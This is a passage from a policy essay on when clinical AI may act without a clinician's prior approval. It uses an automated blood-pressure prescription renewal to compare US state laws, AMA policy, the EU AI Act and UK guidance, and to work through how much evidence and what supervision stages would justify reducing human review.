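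Keeping AI out of therapeutic conversation is easier to defend, since the relationship is much of the treatment and Tessa showed how badly an unsupervised chatbot can behave. But the law exempts self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy, and a company might argue that its chatbot qualifies. A person who can't afford a therapist may also confide in a general chatbot that nobody designed for therapy. It is also unclear how far the law binds psychiatrists, because its definition of a licensed professional ends with an exception for physicians.

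The law also protects therapists' livelihoods. *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2025) quotes a description of the law's aims that includes "protecting the jobs of Illinois' thousands of qualified behavioral health providers". The act's stated purpose mentions only people who seek therapy. Both aims may be sincere, but a law meant only to protect patients would probably make some provision for AI that proved safer than having no therapist.

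Several states reserve a different decision for people, the decision to refuse payment for care. Under California's Senate Bill 1120, which has applied to health insurers since January 2025, software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that determination. Suppose the man's cough continues after he stops lisinopril, and his doctor requests a CT scan of his chest. The insurer's software may approve the scan on its own but may not refuse it. The law requires a human check where a mistake would hurt the patient, much like the rule that software may move people up a queue but not down.

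Texas went further in 2025 with Senate Bill 815, which stops insurers from using AI to "make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination" (quoted by Pierce in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*). The word "partly" could cover software that drafts a refusal for a doctor to sign, which California's law allows. Texas also authorized its insurance department to audit how insurers use such systems.

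That power matters because a person can refuse a request with as little thought as they can approve one. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months after an algorithm flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. If it is right, a licensed physician signed every refusal, and a law requiring only that a physician decide would have been hard to enforce against Cigna without records of how long each decision took.

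State laws also don't reach all patients. TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth* mentions a federal pilot that uses AI to speed up prior authorisation in Medicare, the US programme mainly for people over 65. The agency in charge says clinicians will make the final decision to refuse payment. The pilot runs in Texas and other states, but state insurance law generally doesn't apply to Medicare. So an insurer in Houston could break the law by using software to help refuse a scan for a 60-year-old man, while a federal contractor could lawfully use similar software for his 70-year-old neighbour.

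In early 2026, New York's senators took up S7263, a bill that would let people sue the operator of a chatbot that gave advice only a licensed professional may lawfully give. Telling users they were talking to a machine would not protect the operator. It would make the company accountable, whereas the Illinois law puts most of the duties on the therapist. The bill might also lead companies to block harmless answers, since few could say exactly where general information about blood pressure ends and advice to a patient begins. New York legislators have also proposed limits on insurers' use of AI.

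### Who may hold the role

The American Medical Association (AMA) wants the line to depend on who is in charge. In March 2026, some of its members submitted *Resolution 1 (A-26)* (2026), which cited Doctronic in its references. They asked for model laws to stop AI from substituting for a physician in prescribing, and to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers".

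The AMA's delegates took a less absolute position in June. *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026) reports that they told the association to seek laws on AI that works autonomously or semiautonomously, including AI that diagnoses or prescribes. The laws would require such tools to work with the physician-led team, "be used at the direction of the treating physician", have auditable data on safety and efficacy, and preserve the continuity of the patient's care. The delegates also ordered a study of licences for AI. In November they adopted a policy that AI cannot be licensed as a physician, which the AMA announced as "drawing a clear line" between a tool and the practice of medicine.

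"At the direction of" could mean that the treating physician must approve each renewal. It could also mean that she gives a standing instruction that software may renew lisinopril for her stable patients and must stop if one reports a new symptom. That would be autonomous clinical AI, but still at her direction. The AMA's press release suggests the first meaning, since it describes AI as an assistive tool and "not an autonomous decision-maker". But delegates would have had little need to list conditions for autonomous tools if they meant to rule them out.

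Neither meaning easily fits Doctronic. The physician named on its renewals isn't treating the man in any ordinary sense. The policy also wouldn't help people without a primary care provider, who may have no treating physician to give directions.

A report by the AMA's science council makes serious arguments, citing opaque reasoning, uneven standards of transparency, false statements by generative models and the lack of long-term evidence on patient outcomes. Philip Bernard, who chairs the Texas Medical Association's committee on health technology, told Pierce that autonomous agents would break down the relationship between patients and physicians, but nobody has yet measured such a breakdown.

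The association also represents people whose income and standing depend on the answer. It has campaigned for years against letting nurse practitioners and other clinicians do more without physicians. Delegates at the June meeting also affirmed their support for physicians' ownership and governance of medical practices, according to Fierce Healthcare's *From Medicaid work requirement exemptions to AI safeguards in coverage*. Several of the AMA's arguments support supervision by an accountable professional but don't show that she must be a physician. In many US states, a nurse practitioner can prescribe lisinopril on her own authority. If she can also renew it herself, it is hard to see why software that prepares or sends the renewal should need a physician's direction rather than hers.

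The policy on licences has a better justification. A board can suspend a doctor's licence, question her and require her to retrain, and these powers work partly because she has a livelihood and a reputation to lose, which software does not. If a state licensed a program as a physician, the company and the clinic might also claim that the program was accountable, and the man with the swollen tongue would have only the program to hold responsible. A state could write its law to prevent this, but licensing only people is simpler.

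However, refusing to license AI will not stop it from acting alone. Utah allowed Doctronic to do so by waiver, and the FDA allowed LumineticsCore to do so by authorisation, without having to call either a physician. Kallur reports that the AMA's own framework of October 2026 also holds that AI's clinical authority "should be earned through evidence". That is consistent with the licensing policy only if authority to do a task is separate from membership of the profession.

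### Rules that require oversight

The European Union's AI Act describes what human oversight should involve in more detail than any of these American rules. Article 14 applies to AI that the act classes as high-risk. In medicine, this covers most AI that an outside body must assess as a medical device before it goes on sale. The maker has to design the system so that the people overseeing it can do the following:

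- understand its capacities and limits and notice when it is working badly
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article names
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 also requires the hospital or clinic to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. A doctor with forty renewals and no time to read them could cite the requirement for support. The article sets no minimum time, so a court or regulator would have to decide how much is enough.

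The act doesn't require a person to approve every output. Oversight has to match the system's risks, autonomy and setting, so a hospital could let ChestLink report normal X-rays by itself while trained staff monitored its performance. Europe is stricter than the United States about software whose advice a clinician can check. Its device rules cover most software that supplies information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment, even when a doctor reviews that information. A program sold in the United States without FDA review may therefore need an outside assessment in Europe.

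Most of this has yet to take effect. The EU postponed the act's duties for high-risk AI in a law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported that month. The duties for AI in medical devices now start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Those for other high-risk uses, which include software that sorts emergency patients by urgency, start on 2 December 2027. A separate European Commission proposal to revise the medical device rules could loosen their link with the AI Act before then.

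In Britain, the General Medical Council (GMC), which licenses and disciplines doctors, holds them responsible for the decisions they make when they use AI. Its guidance on prescribing, written before generative AI, is more specific. Doctors are responsible for any prescription they sign, including repeats of drugs that a colleague started, and must make sure that each one is safe and appropriate. By that standard, the doctor who approves the forty renewals unread has failed in her duty each time. But the GMC would probably learn of it only if somebody complained, and it has no authority over the company that made the program.

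The World Medical Association, a federation of national medical associations, adopted a statement on AI in October 2025. It supports keeping a "physician in the loop", meaning a doctor oversees the AI and is responsible for the final clinical decision. The statement may influence the codes of national associations, but nobody can enforce it against a hospital.

| Rule | Who is accountable | What follows if that person approves without checking |
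|---|---|---|
| FDA exemption for decision support | The clinician, under ordinary state law | Nothing changes for the software, which stays exempt |
| Illinois law on AI therapy | The therapist | She may face a fine, if the state can prove it |
| California law on refusals of care | The insurer and the professional who decides | The refusal may be unlawful, but the record will look correct |
| AMA policy of June 2026 | The treating physician | Depends on what "direction" means, and on whether states adopt it |
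| EU AI Act, from August 2028 for devices | The maker for the design, the clinic for assigning overseers | The clinic may be at fault if it gave her too little time or training |
| GMC guidance | The doctor who signs | She has broken a professional duty |
| World Medical Association statement | The physician | No direct consequence |

Since 2025, California has required clinics to tell patients when generative AI wrote a message about their health, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed it. A doctor who clicks through forty draft replies without reading them can still leave out the notice, and her patients will believe that she wrote them. This would break the law, but only her own account is likely to show whether she read them.

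### The lisinopril renewal from place to place

Whether AI may legally send the man's renewal to the pharmacy without a clinician approving it first depends on where he lives. In Utah it could be lawful in phase two, if the state extends the waiver and lets that group of drugs move on from phase one. In Illinois the therapy law wouldn't apply, because lisinopril isn't therapy as that law defines it, but ordinary licensing law allows only licensed people to prescribe. In England a pharmacist may supply the drug only on a prescription from a doctor or another authorised prescriber, and software doesn't qualify as either.

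If a doctor approves the same renewal without reading it, it goes through in all three places. The patient gets the same tablets from the same program, with no added checks. The doctor can be held legally accountable, which helps if the patient wants an explanation, but nobody has checked him for the cough.

Doctors have long been able to approve repeat supplies of a drug in advance. In most US states, a doctor can authorise a year's refills of lisinopril with one prescription. England has a similar arrangement for up to 12 months, and the pharmacist should ask each time whether anything has changed. Few people would describe this as handing medicine over to a machine, even though no doctor looks at the later supplies.

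There is a good reason to treat the two differently. A doctor who authorises a year's tablets has usually seen the patient and has her own reasons for prescribing the drug at the time, so she can answer for the prescription in a way that the physician named on a Utah renewal can't. But her reasons may be out of date by the eighth month. If the patient has developed a cough by then, the refill will go through unless he or the pharmacist mentions it, whereas Utah's software must ask about side effects before it renews the drug.

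## How could the line be set by evidence, and moved?

When a doctor prescribes a year's supply of lisinopril, she judges from what she knows of the patient today that nobody needs to reconsider each refill. Evidence about a program that renews prescriptions could support a similar judgement about many patients at once. There are proposals to rank such programs by how much they decide, license them as states license clinicians, give them more work as they earn trust, as trainee doctors do, and tie their authority to results. A clinic could use these methods to justify reviewing lisinopril renewals after they are sent instead of before, though it would need evidence from thousands of cases. A doctor could then still own the decision to run the program, but she would no longer own each renewal.

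### Levels of autonomy

In 2020 Danielle Bitterman, Hugo Aerts and Raymond Mak proposed five levels of autonomy for medical AI, much like the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. They used mammograms as an example.

| Level | What the software does with a mammogram | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Data presentation | Highlights suspicious areas for a clinician to examine | The clinician |
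| 2. Decision support | Gives a risk score, which a clinician interprets | The clinician |
| 3. Conditional automation | Decides whether to recommend a biopsy, with a clinician available if the software needs one | Depends on the case |
| 4. High automation | Does the same with no clinician as backup, for a defined group of patients | The developer |
| 5. Full automation | Does the same for any patient in any health system | The developer |

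The US billing codes published by the AMA use a simpler scale. Since 2022, they have sorted AI into three classes. Assistive software detects something for a doctor to interpret, such as a possible tumour on a scan. Augmentative software analyses or measures something, such as blood flow in the heart's arteries estimated from a CT scan, and a doctor still interprets the result. Autonomous software reaches a conclusion without a doctor's involvement at the time, as LumineticsCore does when it tests for diabetic retinopathy. The AMA describes AI as an assistive tool, but it also publishes a code for billing autonomous AI.

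Such scales are flawed because they rank software by its formal role. The lisinopril program would sit at level 2 because a doctor approves each renewal, and she would be liable even if she approved forty without reading them. The levels also don't specify how much evidence a program needs before it moves up.

Still, a shared scale lets legislators and insurers attach duties to each level. Under an earlier AMA policy, reported by Nashville Medical News, developers of autonomous AI for screening, diagnosis or treatment "must accept this liability" when the system fails. A company that has to pay for errors from level 4 upwards has a good reason to test its program before selling it at that level, but also a reason to avoid liability by adding an "approve" button and calling the program decision support. A state that used the levels would therefore need to check how long clinicians spend on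 each case and how often they change the result.

At level 2, the clinician owns the decision but may not feel that she does. At level 4, the developer takes on the liability, but it is unclear whether anyone at the developer or the clinic would feel responsible.

### Licensing AI like a clinician

Utah waived its licensing rules to let Doctronic's software do a licensed professional's work. Eric Bressman criticised the state for not requiring data on refills first. He and his colleagues have proposed a stricter route, in which AI would qualify much as doctors do, through examinations, supervised practice, a defined scope and discipline. Bressman isn't opposed to AI that prescribes, but KSL reports that he compares the present situation to the early 20th century, before US medicine had agreed on national standards for training and licensing doctors.

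Legislators in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services. According to KSL, many of the bills follow a template from the Cicero Institute, a pro-AI think tank whose founder, Joe Lonsdale, also co-founded the AI software company Palantir. In *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, the AMA opposes licensing AI as a physician, but a state could still create a narrower licence for one kind of work.

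Defining an AI's scope makes it easier to choose how to examine it. In Doctronic's own study of telehealth patients, its diagnoses matched the doctors' 80% of the time. An examiner would learn little from that result about prescription renewals, where the patient already has a diagnosis and the danger is that something has changed since.

*Beyond the Exam*, a paper on limits for clinical AI, objects that no examination can settle whether AI should practise, because performing like a physician is different from being accountable like one, and some decisions should stay under human authority however capable AI becomes. Examinations for doctors also work partly because they don't have to cover everything. Someone who passes has usually spent years around patients and would notice a man struggling to breathe even if he had come about his prescription. Software can pass the same examination without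 that ability. Supervised practice would expose some of these weaknesses, but only if the cases that reveal them come up during the supervised period.

Discipline is the hardest part to apply to software, which has no livelihood or reputation to lose. Restricting its work is easy, because the maker can remove a drug from the software's list the same day. Retraining produces a new version, and the old version's record may not apply to it. A warning does nothing unless people at the company act on it.

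A regulator might leave a faulty program running because so many patients depend on it. When a board suspends a doctor, her patients can usually find another. If a state suspended a program that renewed prescriptions for 300,000 people, all of them would lose it on the same day, and some would have no other prescriber.

The best reply is to license the company rather than the software. A state could permit it to run one version of the program for one task, require insurance, and make it arrange for doctors to cover its patients if the state suspended the program. The company would also have to name a physician with the power to switch the program off, who would answer to her own licensing board for how she used that power. States already license pharmacies and laboratories as organisations, so licensing a company would be less novel than licensing a machine. There would also be someone to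 discipline. But that physician would be accountable for running the program without having decided any individual patient's renewal.

### Entrustment

Hospitals already reduce a trainee's supervision on a task step by step as she shows that she can do it, a method called entrustment. Olle ten Cate, a Dutch specialist in medical education, proposed in 2005 that hospitals apply it to units of work such as admitting a patient or writing a prescription. A trainee might write prescriptions unsupervised while a senior doctor still watched her put in a chest drain. The usual scale has five levels of supervision, most of which have a fairly close equivalent for software.

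| Level | The trainee | The renewal program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watches | Runs silently. The clinic compares its decisions with the doctor's but doesn't use them. |
| 2 | Acts with a supervisor present | Prepares renewals for prior review |
| 3 | Acts with a supervisor nearby who checks the work | Sends renewals, and a doctor reviews every one later |
| 4 | Acts unsupervised | Sends renewals, and a doctor reviews a sample |
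| 5 | Supervises others | Checks renewals that clinicians or other programs write |

Supervisors base these decisions on watching the trainee, reading her notes and asking "what if" questions, such as what she would have done if the man on lisinopril had mentioned swollen lips. A clinic can test software the same way by adding such a message to real records and seeing whether the program stops. Silent running also lets the clinic learn about the program's mistakes before they can reach a patient.

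The analogy fails in one important respect, because the trainee feels responsible. When she is unsure, she calls the consultant partly because she is afraid of harming the patient, whereas a program refers a patient to a doctor only because of how people built and trained it. Mesko (2026), in *What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?*, requires a defined scope, clinical evidence, clear liability, and that the AI recognise its limits. His examples of these limits are a patient whose kidneys have recently got worse, one who has started another drug, and one with an unexpected symptom. A clinic can test whether a program recognises all of these, but the trainee's unease might also lead her to call about something nobody had thought to test.

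A further loss is that when a supervisor steps back from an AI program, no person takes over the decision. A trainee would take it over and usually come to feel that it was hers.

Software can also change much faster than a trainee does. A program might handle renewals well on Friday, but over the weekend its maker could replace the model, or the clinic could change its record system so that patients' messages no longer reach the program. Mesko wants continuous monitoring for this reason, especially after updates. A clinic could go further and forbid updates without notice in its contract.

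Software has an advantage over a trainee here too, because the clinic can keep several thousand past cases and run the new version on all of them before using it. Doctors would then have to read only the cases where the old and new versions disagreed. This works for a program that reads records, but less well for a chatbot like Doctronic's, because the new version may ask different questions, and nobody knows how earlier patients would have answered them.

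Entrustment also works only if the supervisor can recognise good work. In the *JAMA* essay on autonomous AI, Emanuel and his co-authors predicted that AI's lead over doctors would grow while "physicians' skills are threatened by AI-induced deskilling" (quoted in TechTarget). If they are right, doctors will get worse at judging whether a program deserves more trust. They could rely on results that don't depend on their skill, such as potassium tests and hospital admissions, but those take longer to collect.

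### How many cases it takes to rule out a rare error

If a program makes a serious error in 1 renewal in 1,000, each renewal has a 0.999 chance of being free of serious error, and the chance that 3,000 in a row are is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. So if a clinic checks 3,000 renewals and finds no serious error, the true rate could still be 1 in 1,000, but it is unlikely to be higher, because a higher rate would give less than a 5% chance of that result. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, in which the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate is about 3 divided by the number of cases checked, provided no errors were found.

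| Renewals checked, with no serious error | Upper 95% limit on the true rate | Time for one doctor at 40 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 12 in 1,000 | About 6 working days |
| 1,250 | 2.4 in 1,000 | About 6 working weeks |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 15 working weeks |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | About 3 years |

One serious error among the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 1.6 in 1,000. The clinic would then need about 4,700 cases in all, with no further serious error, to get back to 1 in 1,000.

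The rule holds only if reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only 60%, the clinic needs 5,000 clean cases to reach the same limit. And if reviewers can't see patients' messages, they can't notice when one is wrongly ignored, so even a million clean cases wouldn't show whether messages about swollen lips were being missed. Utah's agreement rates have the same weakness.

An average can also hide a danger to one group of patients. If 150 of the 3,000 patients have kidney disease and none of them comes to harm, the upper limit on that group's risk of harm is still 20 in 1,000. Lisinopril is more likely to cause high potassium when the kidneys work badly, so the clinic most needs a low upper limit for these patients.

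A clinic can test for dangers it foresees without waiting for real cases. Suppose 1 renewal in 2,000 comes with a message about swollen lips. A sample of 3,000 ordinary renewals would probably include one or two such messages, with a 22% chance of none. The clinic could instead add these messages to 300 old records, in the varied words that patients use. If the program stopped every time, it would probably miss fewer than 1 in 100 such messages. Since only 1 renewal in 2,000 has one, that would mean fewer than 1 missed warning in 200,000 renewals, a rate no clinic could show by counting ordinary cases. The result holds only if the invented messages are as hard to spot as real ones, and patients can be vaguer than testers expect.

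A regulator could judge the program by whether it improves on current practice rather than by a fixed safety standard. National Law Review's *CMS Releases Expansive Clinical Super Intelligence Roadmap* (2026) describes a plan that the US agency in charge of Medicare published on 13 November. The non-binding plan proposes a "better than today" standard for clinical AI, a "competency-based" route to approval with the FDA, and monitoring after launch. National Law Review infers that the agency may support early adoption even where some risks remain.

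That standard is fair to people who would otherwise go without care, but testing whether a program meets it takes more evidence than it might seem. Suppose doctors get 20 renewals in 1,000 wrong and the program gets 10 wrong. A trial would need about 2,300 renewals in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If doctors make a serious error in 1 of every 1,000 renewals and the program makes half as many, the trial would need about 47,000 in each group. A regulator could therefore learn that a program makes fewer errors long before learning whether it makes fewer serious ones. Few clinics know how many of their current renewals are wrong, so they would have to measure that first.

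### The October 2026 framework applied to lisinopril

The AMA's framework for AI agents (AI that carries out a series of steps rather than answering a single question) requires a program that has earned authority to keep it "through demonstrated performance", as Kallur quotes the framework. It lists questions for health care providers under four headings: function, evidence and risk, authority and oversight, and accountability. Providers should return often to the second and third. The lisinopril renewal shows what the answers might look like, though the thresholds here are illustrative, not the AMA's.

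The program renews lisinopril at the current dose, for 90 days, for adults at one clinic who take it for high blood pressure. It passes a patient to a doctor if she is pregnant, her kidney function has fallen, her last potassium test is over a year old, or she has reported a new symptom. The program as the clinic bought it would fail here because it doesn't use patients' messages, so the maker would have to change that before the clinic collected any evidence.

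A missed cough is usually a nuisance, but missed swelling or high potassium can kill, so the clinic sets its limit for those serious errors at 1 in 1,000. Doctors read the full record and write down their own decision before they see the program's. Because the doctors may overlook some serious errors, the clinic continues until it has 5,000 renewals without one. It also runs the test with 300 invented messages and checks blood tests and hospital admissions for three months after each renewal, since potassium can rise without symptoms. At five minutes each, 5,000 renewals would take about 417 hours, or about 42 hours per clinic if ten clinics with similar patients shared the work.

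If the results are good enough, the program sends prescription renewals itself, and a doctor reads every one by the end of the next working day. A mistake would reach the patient, but the patient would usually have taken only a tablet or two before the doctor called. After another 5,000 renewals without a serious error, the doctor could read one in ten, along with every renewal followed by a complaint or hospital admission.

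**Accountability.** Each party's control over the program and ability to prevent harm, two of the framework's criteria, differ from stage to stage.

| Stage | Who answers for one patient's renewal | Who answers for the program |
|---|---|---|
| Prior review | The doctor who approved it | The maker for its design, and the clinic for giving the doctor time to check |
| Later review of every renewal | The physician in charge of the program for letting it go out, and the reviewing doctor for what she noticed and did | The physician in charge, the clinic and the maker |
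| Later review of a sample | The physician in charge, who can usually explain the program's rules but not what it made of this patient | The physician in charge, the clinic and the maker |

Before moving the line, the clinic should decide what would make it move the line back, because afterwards it will have grown used to the hours saved. One serious error that information in the record should have prevented would be enough to bring back prior review for everyone. Prior review would also return if a fault stopped messages from reaching the program, or if the physician in charge left without a successor. A new version of the program would run silently until it had passed the earlier tests.

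The clinic can't rely on the sample alone to detect faults. At forty renewals a day, it sends about 800 a month, and the doctor reads 80 of them. If the message feed broke and serious errors rose to 10 in 1,000, about eight patients a month would get a dangerous renewal, but the doctor's sample would have only about a 55% chance of including any of those renewals. An automatic daily check that messages were still arriving would detect the fault much sooner. Patients and pharmacists also need a way to reach the physician in charge directly.

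The clinic judges its own evidence and saves money if the program passes. The framework isn't binding, and Vaidya (2026), in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*, notes that industry groups have produced guidance of this kind in the absence of federal regulation. A hurried clinic could answer every question in an afternoon. The framework would be more useful if someone outside the clinic applied it. An insurer could ask for the evidence before covering the program, or a state could require it as a condition of a waiver like Utah's. A clinic with no evidence would also find it hard to defend moving the line if it were taken to court. These measures wouldn't stop a clinic from being careless, but they would leave a record that a patient's lawyer could read.

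### Responsibility for a system instead of a case

All of these methods shift responsibility from the doctor who decides one patient's renewal to someone who runs a program. This doesn't have to weaken accountability, because a physician who spent six months testing the program knows far more about its errors than a doctor who clicked "approve" forty times. In its August guidance on the physician's role, the AMA asks doctors to apply their judgement and accountability "where they create the greatest value for patients". For stable patients on a low-risk drug, that might well be in running the program.

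Whether a physician would feel responsible depends on how the clinic sets up the job. If she wrote the program's rules, reviews its failures every week and can switch it off, she has the control, close knowledge and investment that make work feel like one's own. She has almost none of these if a company prints her name on thousands of renewals. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told the Associated Press that he envisions doctors managing thousands more patients than they can today, and a doctor with that many would be unlikely to know any of them well.

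Distance could still weaken a physician's sense of agency. In the experiments on orders, people who gave commands showed signs of feeling less agency when someone else delivered the shock, and a physician who sets a program's rules is further from the patient than they were from their victims. A clinic could reduce the distance by having her, rather than the complaints office, call every patient the program harms. No one has tested whether this would make her more careful, but it would make it harder for her to think of the harm as a percentage.

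Regular meetings might also help. A resolution submitted to the AMA (2026) in April proposed meetings, for example weekly or monthly, to review the outcomes of all patients whose care had involved AI recommendations, including delayed consequences. This would correct a weakness of most later review, which covers the decision but not what happened to the patient. Reviewing every patient would take too long, though. A clinic with 200 renewals a week would need over three hours to spend a minute on each, before discussing any other use of AI. Reviewing ten cases picked at random, plus everyone who had come to harm, would leave time to discuss what the program had missed.

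The AMA advises health systems putting AI into practice to establish executive accountability. An executive can pay for reviewers' time, which a physician often can't. But an executive who has never treated the patients is poorly placed to judge whether a swollen lip should have stopped a renewal. The clinic therefore needs both, and the physician needs the authority to stop the program without asking the executive first.

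Suppose the program is in its last stage, and the man ends up on a ventilator because the program missed his message about his lips. The physician in charge could tell him that she had let it renew lisinopril for patients like him, that it had made no serious error in 10,000 renewals, and that it should have stopped when he wrote. She could add that she had switched it off that morning. She couldn't tell him why he in particular got the drug, because nobody had considered his case before the program sent the prescription.
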